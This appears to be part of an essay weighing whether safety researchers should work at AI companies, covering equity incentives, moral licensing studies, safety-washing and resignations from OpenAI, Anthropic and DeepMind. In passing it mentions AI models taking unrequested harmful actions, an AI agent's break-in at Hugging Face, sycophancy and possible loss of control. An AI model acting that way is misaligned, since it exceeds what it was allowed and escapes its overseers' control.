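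Alexander also shows that the fear is older than the companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Alexander adds that a plot to sell a product by making people afraid of it would be "incredibly dumb".

Parts of this evidence are weaker than he suggests. Few of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. Hinton also worked for Google until 2023, but he quit to warn people about the technology, so he was hardly promoting the company. Still, many people believed in the danger before the companies did, and anyone who thinks the companies invented it has to explain why.

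Anthropic's prospectus, written for potential investors, is another place to look for a sales pitch. The company listed 88 risks, beginning with its models taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. It also warned that it might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophe. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. This suggests the company didn't think talk of extinction would help sell shares. It may make a different pitch to customers, who don't read prospectuses.

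*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the milder claim that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product. Alexander's evidence doesn't count against this claim, because a company whose staff are sincere can still choose which of their beliefs to publicise.

His reply also doesn't address the reasons for staying. It supports "AI could kill everyone", but not "my working here makes that less likely" or "better us than a less careful company". Independent experts who share the fear disagree about those claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Alexander cites as worried, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

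No one could have believed that Anthropic makes the world safer before Anthropic existed. In 2017 Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. That worry predates the company and seems sincere, but it could have led him either to start a company or to decide against it. Albergotti quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but thinks their worry makes things worse. He argues that if even they are building AI, it looks acceptable for anyone to do it.

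### Whether the job changes the belief

Nearly all the safety staff at a company may believe that their work there helps. This could be due to influence, if their jobs persuaded them, or selection, if people who already believed it were more likely to take the jobs.

Selection can make a belief more common among a company's staff than among experts in general, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that out of 1,000 qualified researchers, 200 think that safety work at a frontier company helps. Half of those 200 take such jobs, and so do 5% of the other 800. The companies now have 100 believers and 40 doubters, so 71% of their safety staff believe in the work. Only 20% of all the qualified researchers do, so an outsider who took the staff's view as the experts' verdict would be mistaken.

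Anthropic deliberately selects for commitment. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that its interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up on AI for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted they wouldn't be happy, and later wrote that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Two former employees told Axios that the question was new, though some candidates apparently got it in 2025. The question probably deters a few people who only want the money. But Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching, so it also favours people who have learned what to say.

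Selection may look harmless to Maya. If she believed in the work before she applied, her salary can't have caused the belief. But suppose 100 honest researchers each estimate how much good they would do at the company, and the true answer is none. Half guess too high and half too low. The 50 who guess too high take the jobs. Money hasn't biased any of them, yet all of them overestimate their usefulness. Someone who has taken the job should therefore suspect that her estimate was one of the high ones. (The 50 who stayed away are wrong too, in the other direction.)

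To separate influence from selection, an outside researcher would need to know what people thought before they applied. She could question all the applicants, then follow those who narrowly got the job and those who narrowly missed it. If selection explains the staff's views, the new hires' views should already differ from those of researchers who never applied, and should change little after they join. If influence explains them, the two groups of applicants should start with similar views, which should diverge after one group is hired.

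Suppose the hires and the rejected applicants both rate the value of the company's safety work at 6 out of 10. Two years later, the hires rate it at 8 and the rejected applicants still rate it at 6. The job has probably changed the hires' minds. (If the rejected applicants had fallen to 4 and the hires hadn't moved, disappointment would better explain the gap.) But the hires may have changed their minds for good reasons, because they have seen things that outsiders haven't.

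METR's embedded staff would make a useful comparison, since they have close access to Anthropic but aren't paid by it. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies give it free use of their models. If METR's staff also moved from 6 to 8, the hires had probably learned something true. If only the hires moved, their pay or loyalty to colleagues would be the more likely cause.

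### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17% above the price the company had set, according to Mint. If holdings rose in proportion, the average employee's stake went from about $44 million to about $51 million. The share marketplace Hill had estimated that about 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each and nearly 600 held more than $100 million. In August, Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, so the average stake is worth more than 100 years of that salary.

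Anthropic employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day, but many can't sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Until then, even those who want to sell to end the conflict of interest have to keep most of their shares.

Maya's shares give her a reason to be lenient toward the company when she makes decisions that affect the share price. If she holds $20 million in shares and is writing a report that would delay a model and lower the price by 5%, finishing it would cost her $1 million. Privately changing her mind about extinction wouldn't affect the price. But any unvested shares give her a second reason to be lenient, because she would lose them if she concluded that the job does more harm than good and left.

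### Should safety staff refuse equity?

Some people in the field argue that safety staff, or at least those who judge whether a model is safe, should refuse equity. Anthropic already applies a version of this rule to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's board. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the trust's five trustees as "financially disinterested". However, thezvi notes that the founders and employees, who own shares, can together overrule the trust.

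The main argument for keeping equity is that employees can give it away. Suppose Maya joined early, has $20 million in vested shares and pledges half of them to charity. Anthropic's three-to-one match would add $30 million, so charities would get $40 million that they would not have received if she had refused the shares.

But a pledge doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Maya now has $10 million of her own that depends on the share price, and her charities have $40 million. If she cares about them as much as about herself, a 5% fall would feel like losing $2.5 million instead of $1 million, so her stake in the company's success has grown even though she has become less selfish.

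One Anthropic employee who has pledged half of their equity accepts that the pledged money still biases them, but doubts that refusing the equity would have helped much. Colleagues have pledged far more to similar causes, so anyone who wants those causes funded already has a strong reason to want Anthropic to do well. That may well be right, but it means the bias affects everyone who wants those causes funded, including employees who give up their own shares.

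The same employee says they rarely think about the value of their equity when they argue for something that would cost the company money, and that friends, status and a secure job probably bias them more. A critic replied that people often don't notice what influences them. The valuation experiments support both of them, because participants badly underestimated their own bias and were biased even when no money was at stake. Safety staff would therefore probably still be somewhat biased without equity.

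Safety staff who refused equity would earn far less than capabilities staff, because equity is a large part of pay at these companies. Some researchers who are only moderately interested in safety might then choose capabilities work. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash. They would then have no stake in the share price, though they would still have a salary to lose.

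Whether refusing equity makes an employee more believable depends on who is listening. Holding equity may help Maya when she argues for a delay in a meeting, because she can tell her colleagues it will cost her money too, but if she tells the public that a model is safe, she will be more believable if she gains nothing from its release. The case for taking cash instead of equity is therefore strongest for the few people whose judgement decides whether a model is released, and weaker for a researcher who publishes methods that anyone can test. Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design its model's character, decided to accept equity for now, while managing his finances so that he could leave comfortably.

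### Critics and funders have incentives too

People outside the companies also gain from their beliefs. Albergotti called Sacks's accusation a convenient line for those in the White House who want AI to move faster, and for some of Anthropic's competitors. A campaign group that warns of extinction would lose its donors if the danger went away, so its campaigners have a financial reason to believe that AI could kill everyone. Alexander's reputation is also at stake, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity.

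The funders are closely tied to the companies they might want to restrain. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who have funded much AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the price the company set, KSL reports, though Mint notes that the pledges aren't binding. Many non-profits hope for some of this money, so they have a reason to want the share price to rise and to avoid offending the people who will give the money away. Groups that annoy Anthropic's staff may get fewer donations, even if nobody threatens them. But the staff disagree among themselves, and some may choose to fund the company's critics.

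An outsider should therefore discount a critic's word in the same way as an employee's. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a campaigner would say Maya's staying doesn't help if it doesn't, and an 80% chance that he would say so even if it does. If Maya's word has already raised the outsider's confidence that her staying helps from 50% to 54%, the campaigner's word lowers it back to 50%, and the outsider will have to find out what her work has changed.

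## Moral licensing: does safety work excuse the rest?

Even if the outsider finds that Maya's work makes her company's models safer, he may still worry about its side effects. Maya might object less to a rushed release because she feels she has done her part. Engineers on other teams might worry less about safety because she is there, and the public might forgive the company more. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for people's claimed tendency to allow themselves to behave worse after doing, or getting credit for, something good.

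Psychologists have proposed two explanations for moral licensing. One is moral credits, in which a good deed earns credit that a person can later spend on a bad one. The other is moral credentials, in which a good deed changes how a later act looks. For example, a manager who has just objected to racist remarks may prefer a white applicant to an equally qualified Black one and still feel sure that he isn't racist. If Maya were relying on moral credits, she would think the rushed release was somewhat reckless but feel entitled to let it pass. If she were relying on credentials, she would decide that it couldn't be reckless, because someone as careful as she is had agreed to it.

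### Offsetting and consistency

Licensing is easy to confuse with offsetting, which is a deliberate argument that a good act cancels a harm. A traveller who pays to remove the carbon from her flight is making this argument, and anyone can check it by comparing the tonnes removed with the tonnes emitted. A safety researcher who says her work does more good than harm is making the same kind of argument.

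Licensing occurs only if the good deed leads to extra harm. If the traveller would have flown once anyway, but flies twice because she pays for carbon removal, licensing explains the second flight. In the most favourable of Maya's earlier cases, her job did 3.4 units more good than harm. If her successes made her wave through releases she would otherwise have stopped, and those releases did 1 unit of harm, the balance would fall to 2.4.

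Good deeds can also encourage more good deeds, which psychologists call moral consistency. Someone who gives blood may start to see herself as generous and then give to charity. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists conditions that seem to favour one effect or the other. Recent good deeds and those that require no sacrifice tend to produce licensing, while older ones and those that require sacrifice tend to produce consistency. People who think of a good deed as progress towards a goal are also more prone to licensing than people who think of it as a commitment. Donnelly adds that researchers don't understand the pattern well. If it holds, signing an open letter is more likely to license bad conduct than giving up a better-paid job to work on safety.

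### How strong the effect is

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller did the best-known early experiments in 2001. They gave some people a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements, and those people were later more willing to say that a stereotypically male job suited a man better. In another experiment, people who had picked a woman or a Black candidate for one job were later more willing to pass over someone from the same group for another.

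*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 similar studies, with 7,397 participants, and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. This means that if you picked one person at random from the licensed group and one from the comparison group, the licensed person would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing didn't exist. But published studies had found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers or journals had left weaker results unpublished.

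In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) tried to correct for this bias in two ways. If small studies, which are less precise, are published only when their results are striking, the least precise studies will report the largest effects. The first method extends that trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and it gave an effect of −0.05, essentially zero. The second estimates how often studies without a significant result go unpublished, and it gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high. Large replications fit that range, since two sets of studies with 801 and 1,274 participants found no effect and one with 3,134 participants found 0.15.

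The most informative analysis so far, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella and colleagues, 2025), covers 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The licensing effect was 0.65 when people gave their answers to an experimenter or got feedback on them, and 0.13 when nobody was observing them. After a correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and roughly zero.

This suggests that licensing is mostly about reputation. Once other people think well of someone, she can behave slightly worse and keep their good opinion. However, the result for observed conduct comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and after the correction, plausible values range from 0 to 0.79. Monin and Miller had found licensing even when the second audience didn't know about the earlier good deed, but the comparison that later analysts took from that experiment had only 21 participants.

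The analysis is also some evidence against the moral credentials explanation, which says that a good deed licenses a later act by changing how that act looks. If so, the effect should be largest when the later act is open to interpretation. Rotella and colleagues found no such difference, although their coders and the participants may have disagreed about which acts were ambiguous.

So the evidence gives little reason to think that safety staff privately excuse themselves because of their good work. They might do so in front of colleagues, where much of office life happens. But the observers in these experiments were mostly strangers who knew of only one or two things the person had done, while Maya's colleagues have known her for years.

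### Companies that do good

Two field experiments on workers whose employer does good found opposite results. List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 people online and told some of them that the firm gave money to charity. When told about the donations, 24% more workers shirked their main duties.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, object that this result was statistically significant only when the firm used the phrase "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project" to describe its donation.

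In their own experiment, Burbano and Chiles paid online workers to make phone calls and report what happened. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls the workers had made. Out of five calls, workers who had heard about the employer's good works lied about 0.65 fewer on average, a slightly larger reduction than from signing an honour code (0.54). But hearing about the good works didn't stop workers from claiming bonuses they hadn't earned. Workers who said they volunteered for charities also lied more, which fits the idea that people use their own good deeds to excuse bad ones.

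The two experiments can both be right if an employer's good deeds license workers to misbehave only when the workers get some of the credit. But all of this misconduct hurt the employer. If capabilities staff at an AI company reacted like the shirkers, they would do less work, which would delay the next model.

Ormiston and Wong (2013) studied moral licensing in companies. In *License to Ill*, they argue that responsible conduct earns leaders moral credits, which allow them to treat employees, customers or the public less ethically. According to Nealon's account for the University of California, the study covered 49 companies from the 2002 Fortune 500 list. For roughly every five good actions, a company later took one bad one, and the tendency was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image. But this is only a correlation. A company that operates in more countries has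 more chances to do both good and harm. The study also chose companies whose chief executives got a fair amount of press coverage, which may have made both good and bad actions easier to find.

Nealon gives the example of BP. In 2008 its chief executive, Tony Hayward, said its safety record was among the best in the industry, and the company ran safety training for its staff. In 2010 managers missed warning signs on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, and an explosion there killed 11 people. Moral licensing could explain this, but BP may also never have been as safe as it claimed.

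### Maya and her own work

If Maya's safety work made her feel entitled to let other risks pass, she would object less to risky decisions soon after a success, especially one her colleagues had praised. A company could look for this in its records of who raised concerns before each release, but it would have to leave out decisions that her success had made safer. If she has just fixed a fault in a coding model, she has good reason to object less to that model's release, but not to the rushed launch of an unrelated video model.

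Nobody has published such a comparison. Some safety staff, such as Evan Hubinger and Tomek Korbak, have criticized their employers in public. But people who had quietly stopped objecting wouldn't appear in the news.

Even if the job does cause moral licensing, Maya's replacement would probably be just as affected. That would be a reason to change how the company runs its safety team, but only a weak reason for Maya to resign.

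### Colleagues on other teams

Capabilities staff could also take credit for good work they didn't do. In 2011 Maryam Kouchaki reported that people were more willing to express prejudiced attitudes after learning that other members of their group had behaved without prejudice. She called this vicarious moral licensing. An engineer who fears that AI could kill everyone might similarly feel better about speeding it up because her company employs people like Maya.

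If Maya's team tests every model for dangerous chemistry knowledge, an engineer who doesn't repeat those tests is dividing the work sensibly, not showing moral licensing. Licensing would show up in how engineers handle risks that the safety team doesn't cover. A company could test for it by assigning safety researchers to a randomly chosen half of its product teams in January and to the other half in July. If licensing occurs, the first group should take more shortcuts than the second on unrelated matters, such as data security, between January and July. If the product teams instead pick up the safety researchers' attitudes, the first group should take fewer.

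There is no such study of an AI company. OpenAI's decision to dissolve its superalignment team in 2024 is a poor natural test. Licensing predicts that capabilities staff would have become more careful without the team, but they also learned from the decision what the leadership cared about, which could easily have made them less careful. Burbano and Chiles give some reason to expect better conduct from people who think their employer does good. List and Momeni's result is a warning to any company that tells all its staff they share the credit for its safety work.

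### Safety-washing

Critics also say safety teams make the company look better than it is. They call this safety-washing, after "greenwashing", in which a polluting company advertises its care for the environment. It can happen without anyone lying. Maya's research could be excellent and still reassure the public about products it has nothing to do with.

People judge wrongdoing less harshly when the wrongdoer has a good record. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* describes research in which people condemned a hit-and-run or an affair less if they knew the person had helped the homeless. A good image may also help with hiring. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List report an experiment with more than 1,100 job seekers, which found that advertising work as socially oriented helps a firm attract employees.

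A researcher could test for safety-washing by describing the same break-in by an AI agent to two groups and telling only one of them that the company publishes a lot of safety research. If that group wanted a smaller fine, its members might have been licensing the company, or they might have reasoned that a careful company's accident was more likely to be bad luck. The researcher could rule out the second explanation by telling both groups that a manager had ignored a written warning, so that the company's record was no longer evidence about the cause.

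A reputation for safety can also make the public judge a company's misconduct more harshly. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* notes that Volkswagen's misconduct followed well-received reports about making its cars greener, but those reports made the company look more hypocritical afterwards. Similarly, much of the criticism of Anthropic's dropped pause commitment and its leaked draft bill came from people who had expected more of it than of its rivals.

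### The case against safety research at these companies

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, believes that technical safety researchers do more harm than good by working at them. Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, gives four reasons:

- **The work can't keep up.** Engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, so researchers won't find general methods for containing them in time.
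- **Safety work helps capabilities.** Methods for inspecting and aligning models also make them easier to sell, and research on a dangerous ability can inspire colleagues to build it.
- **Competition changes the job.** Managers can order a researcher to do work she never signed up for, and she must comply or be fired. Long hours among people with the same pay also cloud her judgement.
- **The company uses her for safety-washing.** Looking serious about safety helps it recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

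The first reason, if true, would make safety research useless but not harmful. The second is a real harm, which Maya already counts in her 10 units of harm. Only the fourth is about licensing, and it explains why Ellen has the seemingly odd preference that "less talented sketchy-looking people" join these companies, since nobody would find them reassuring.

80,000 Hours, whose job listings Ellen had criticised, disagreed, replying that working at these companies can be the best step for some people, even outside safety roles. A commenter on the post argued that the companies may well develop superintelligence with or without safety people. The commenter said that if a worried researcher turned the job down, someone less skilled and less motivated would take it, and the safety-washing would continue almost as effectively. The commenter also thought that an organisation's members gradually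 come to share beliefs, so a company will take the danger more seriously if people there argue persuasively that AI could kill everyone.

This is a good reply about any one researcher, because the company would look much the same if Maya left quietly. But Ellen wants a whole community to stop endorsing these jobs, and the reply is weaker against that. If everyone on the safety teams quit publicly, the models would still exist, but the reassurance would largely disappear.

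Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the reassurance prevents. Suppose a safety team lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and a strict law would lower it by 5. If the team's reputation makes the law 10 percentage points less likely to pass, it adds back half a point of risk, so the team still lowers risk by 1.5 points overall. The reputation would cancel out the team's work only if it made the law 40 points less likely to pass. Neither Ellen nor the people who replied offer an estimate of this kind.

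Staff who stay can also make their employer look less reassuring. When Hubinger says publicly that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence, he makes it harder for Anthropic to use his work as proof that everything is under control. But a company can still benefit from such honesty by presenting it as a sign of openness.

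## What former staff say about how their reasons changed

Someone who stays at an AI company because she believes it is careful, or that its leaders listen to her, has a reason to leave once she stops believing that. Since 2024, some people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have explained in public what they had stopped believing. Most did safety work, though two of the best known, Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh, were capabilities researchers.

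On 5 October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of the three companies under the title "What Would You Do If Your Employer Could Destroy the World?" In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, the Chinese writer 不懂经 (2026) concludes from the interviews that these people already knew AI was dangerous, that some joined for that reason, and that they later lost trust in the companies and the people running them. This fits several of the safety staff, but the individual accounts differ more than it suggests.

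### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, meaning how companies and governments should manage powerful AI. He had also talked to people at Anthropic since its founding. He told New York Magazine that he kept hearing the same plan, which was to gather a lot of power, become an important player, and then use that power and credibility to do good. He compared this to running up a moral debt. A company takes risks now and promises to make up for them later, but it gains its power by building the technology it calls dangerous. 不懂经 adds that the company can put off keeping that promise for as long as any rival keeps going.

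Kokotajlo tried to change OpenAI from the inside. He said its leaders were good at hearing everyone out and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. He quit OpenAI in April 2024 due to "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as he wrote online (Gizmodo, *Daniel Kokotajlo*). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do anything a human can.) He refused to promise not to criticise the company but kept his shares in the end, according to New York Magazine. He later led the group that wrote *AI 2027*.

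William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there, during which he worked on its superalignment team. On the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, he said he used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the *Titanic*. Apollo's engineers planned for failures and could bring a damaged spacecraft home, while the *Titanic* sailed with too few lifeboats because people trusted the ship. He decided that OpenAI was behaving like a company in a hurry to release products, and he didn't want to work on the *Titanic*. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024.

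Jan Leike, who co-led the same team, wrote when he resigned in May that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it was the best place in the world to do his research. He no longer thought so, and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (also quoted in Pawar, 2025). Less than two weeks later he announced that he would continue the work at Anthropic, so his reason for working at an AI company had not changed.

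Dylan Scandinaro made the opposite move in February 2026, leaving safety work at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. VKTR quotes him as saying there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it". The two moves would conflict only if both men were trying to join the most careful company. A researcher who wants to make a company safer may do more good at a less careful one, provided its leaders listen.

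Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, including time on the superalignment team, then joined Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He told New York Magazine that OpenAI justified itself by stressing how much good AI would do, so it had to play down the most extreme risks to some extent. Anthropic, he said, stressed the danger, but its argument depended on its rivals being villains. If neither OpenAI nor China would act responsibly, Anthropic had to push ahead. On his account, each company's argument led it to build stronger AI.

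### Safety staff who left in 2026

*Why I Left Anthropic* reproduces the letter that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote to his colleagues before his last day, 9 February. He had joined two years earlier, after his PhD, wanting to contribute to AI safety, and wrote that he had achieved what he wanted. He had studied sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. He had also helped build defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and Anthropic had put them into use.

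Sharma also wrote that people at the company constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took this to suggest that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. But Sharma said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, and he didn't say that Anthropic had got worse. He warned of peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He wanted to live with more integrity and perhaps take a degree in poetry. None of the usual reasons for staying clearly failed in his case, and he may have left because he had finished what he came to do.

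Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that permitted "killer drones", according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*. If he left because of the deal, he had lost trust in the company's restraint over military uses, but he needn't have changed his mind about the risk of extinction or his own research. A colleague who stayed to reduce that risk could agree with him about the deal.

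Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team, worried about jobs. She told New York Magazine that debates about AI safety focus on present-day bias and human extinction, and tend to neglect the economic shock in between. She expects the transition to be painful and wants to make it gentler. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, also left after expressing discomfort with the direction of his team's work.

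Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he describes a dilemma that many of his friends in safety research feel: if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they continue, they may be taking part in enormous harm.

Benton thinks that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. Anthropic hasn't had an incident as bad as the break-in at Hugging Face, but he attributes that partly to luck. He would count it as a success if AI merely kept improving at today's pace, because the companies want to go much faster. Such a limit seems technically achievable to him, but he thinks the political will is missing, along with legal protection for companies that might break competition law by agreeing to slow down together. He doubts that the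 will can develop while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, since a company could lose control of its models without the public knowing. He hopes to show at METR that independent checks are possible.

He didn't write that his safety work at Anthropic was useless. He may have thought that it was good and that the job at METR was better. If so, a colleague who is better at research than at evaluating companies could agree with everything he wrote and still stay at Anthropic.

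### The author of OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned in October after three and a half years. Unlike Leike, he hadn't joined to prevent a catastrophe. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he says he thought he was building tools to help people do their work and manage their calendars.

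OpenAI's method was "iterative deployment", which means releasing a model, finding out what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. Robinson thinks this worked well for chatbots, but that AI agents need far more care than models did even a few months earlier because they act in the world by themselves. In an Atlantic essay, which the blogger Zvi quotes at length, he wrote that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety.

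Robinson felt that he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but constant launches made that next to impossible, leaving him and his colleagues hardly any time to think about changing anything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Kokotajlo had found leaders who agreed with him but did nothing.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. But Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism correct. He described Robinson as sober, productive and someone who hadn't arrived with fixed opinions about extinction. Achiam's support is useful because he has no resignation of his own to justify.

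Another OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", defended iterative deployment. He argued that if the models are now too dangerous to scale much further, the company learned this by releasing them. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, regrets helping to spread the term. He still thinks companies should learn from real use, but says they took the phrase as permission to be sloppy and to ship models with known faults. He has since founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies.

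### Two capabilities researchers

Jacob Coxon started at OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, four months before he resigned. He told New York Magazine that at first the job felt like any other mathematical research, and he left the philosophy and strategy to others. By the end he was frightened of the models he would soon be helping to train. He still had to give existing models ideas and supervise them closely, but he expected one of the next few models to have research ideas as good as a person's.

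Coxon had assumed that by the time superintelligence was close, all of society would treat it as a serious problem. Then he spoke to Anthropic's head of research about the plans for the coming year. He gathered from these conversations that some people there no longer expected regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He decided to resign and tell people why, and had no plan beyond that.

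He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing more to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) reproduces his resignation post, which accuses both companies of acting irresponsibly. He added that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press.

On this account, Coxon had stayed because he assumed that the danger was other people's responsibility, not because he thought he was replaceable or his company was careful. He left when he saw that they weren't dealing with it. He also said that staying at a lab had been a way to cope with feeling powerless, because someone who watches the next model being trained feels involved, and so a little safer. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now that he had left, and asking who would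 protect him. Safety staff give neither motive among their public reasons for staying.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024. He trained models to operate computers and later led a team that built internal research tools. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he was drawn by Anthropic's founding idea that the people who build powerful AI should understand its risks and make real sacrifices to avoid them. He still thinks the company chooses altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world.

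He grew disturbed by how strong a case anyone needed for a decision that might let Anthropic fall behind. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He quit in late August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

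Zarkesh mainly argues that people who believe "better us than a less careful company" have a reason to go on thinking badly of their rivals, because they can defend pushing ahead only if those rivals are worse. For someone who sees herself as altruistic, a kinder view of OpenAI makes her own work harder to defend. "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left", he wrote. While he was still at Anthropic, he had described its culture as a "hive mind", ITHome reports. He now thinks he was too prejudiced against Sam Altman, although he understands why Anthropic's staff distrust OpenAI.

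In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe was 20% if the careful company led and 30% if a rival did, and taking part lowered the overall risk by 2 points, not counting the faster race. Suppose the faster race adds 1.5 points. Staff who believe those figures will think the company does slightly more good than harm. But if the risk is really 25% when a rival leads, taking part lowers the overall risk by only 1 point, which is less than the faster race adds, so the company does more harm than good. Zarkesh thinks overestimating the danger from rivals also makes the race more dangerous, because a company that distrusts its rivals is less likely to reach an agreement with them.

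He doesn't want Anthropic to close. He gives it a great deal of credit for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next model and moving capabilities researchers to safety work. He thinks it could now do a lot of good if it trusted its rivals more.

### Which belief gave way

| Person | Work | What seems to have given way | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Safety (governance) | Trust in OpenAI's leaders, and his own influence on them | Led the group behind *AI 2027* |
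| Saunders | Safety | OpenAI's restraint | Testified to the Senate |
| Leike | Safety | OpenAI's priorities | Moved to Anthropic |
| Wu | Safety | The case each company made for itself | Left Anthropic too |
| Sharma | Safety | Nothing clearly | Planned to write and perhaps study poetry |
| Turner | Safety | DeepMind's restraint over military use, if the deal was his reason | Unclear |
| Benton | Safety | The hope that companies can restrain themselves while they compete | Joined METR |
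| Robinson | Safety | OpenAI's restraint, and his chance of changing it | Criticised the company in public |
| Coxon | Capabilities | His estimate of the danger, and the belief that others would deal with it | Warned the public |
| Zarkesh | Capabilities | "Better us than a less careful company" | Wrote to his former colleagues |

Only Coxon describes becoming much more frightened of the technology itself. Robinson also thinks the danger has grown, but his main complaint is that OpenAI's habits haven't kept up with it. Zvi says Robinson isn't that worried about existential risk, but Robinson told WBOI that he worries most about losing control of AI, though he thinks that is still a little way off.

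Leike, Saunders and Robinson changed their minds about facts. They could still think that working on safety inside a careful company is a good idea, and Leike acted on that belief by joining another company. If OpenAI had given Leike's team the computing power it promised, or if Robinson had had time to change its culture, they might have stayed.

Zarkesh and Wu also changed their minds about the argument "better us than a less careful company", which they think encourages the people who use it to exaggerate their rivals' faults. Kokotajlo also objects to the argument, because a promise to do good later can excuse almost any risk now. A new safety team or a better chief executive wouldn't resolve these objections.

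Benton accepts that his colleagues mean well, and that if they left, less conscientious people would replace them. But he has concluded that good intentions inside one company can't overcome the pressure on all AI companies.

None of the ten says he left because he found he was irreplaceable. People who believe their employer would replace them may still leave because they have found something better to do or don't want to take part. These accounts therefore provide little evidence about whether "if I left, someone else would do my job" is true.

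### How much to believe

People who are content with their jobs rarely publish letters about them. Suppose that 100 safety researchers work at a company, and 60 of them have good reasons for staying. Over two years, five of those 60 leave, and so do 15 of the other 40. One of the first group and five of the second write public letters. The public reads six letters, five of them by people who didn't have good reasons for staying, and may conclude that hardly anybody at the company does.

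Most departures have nothing to do with protest. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. Meta kept 64%, so OpenAI's losses were about normal for a large technology company. VKTR reported that two other researchers who left Anthropic around the same time as Sharma said only that they wanted to "start something new".

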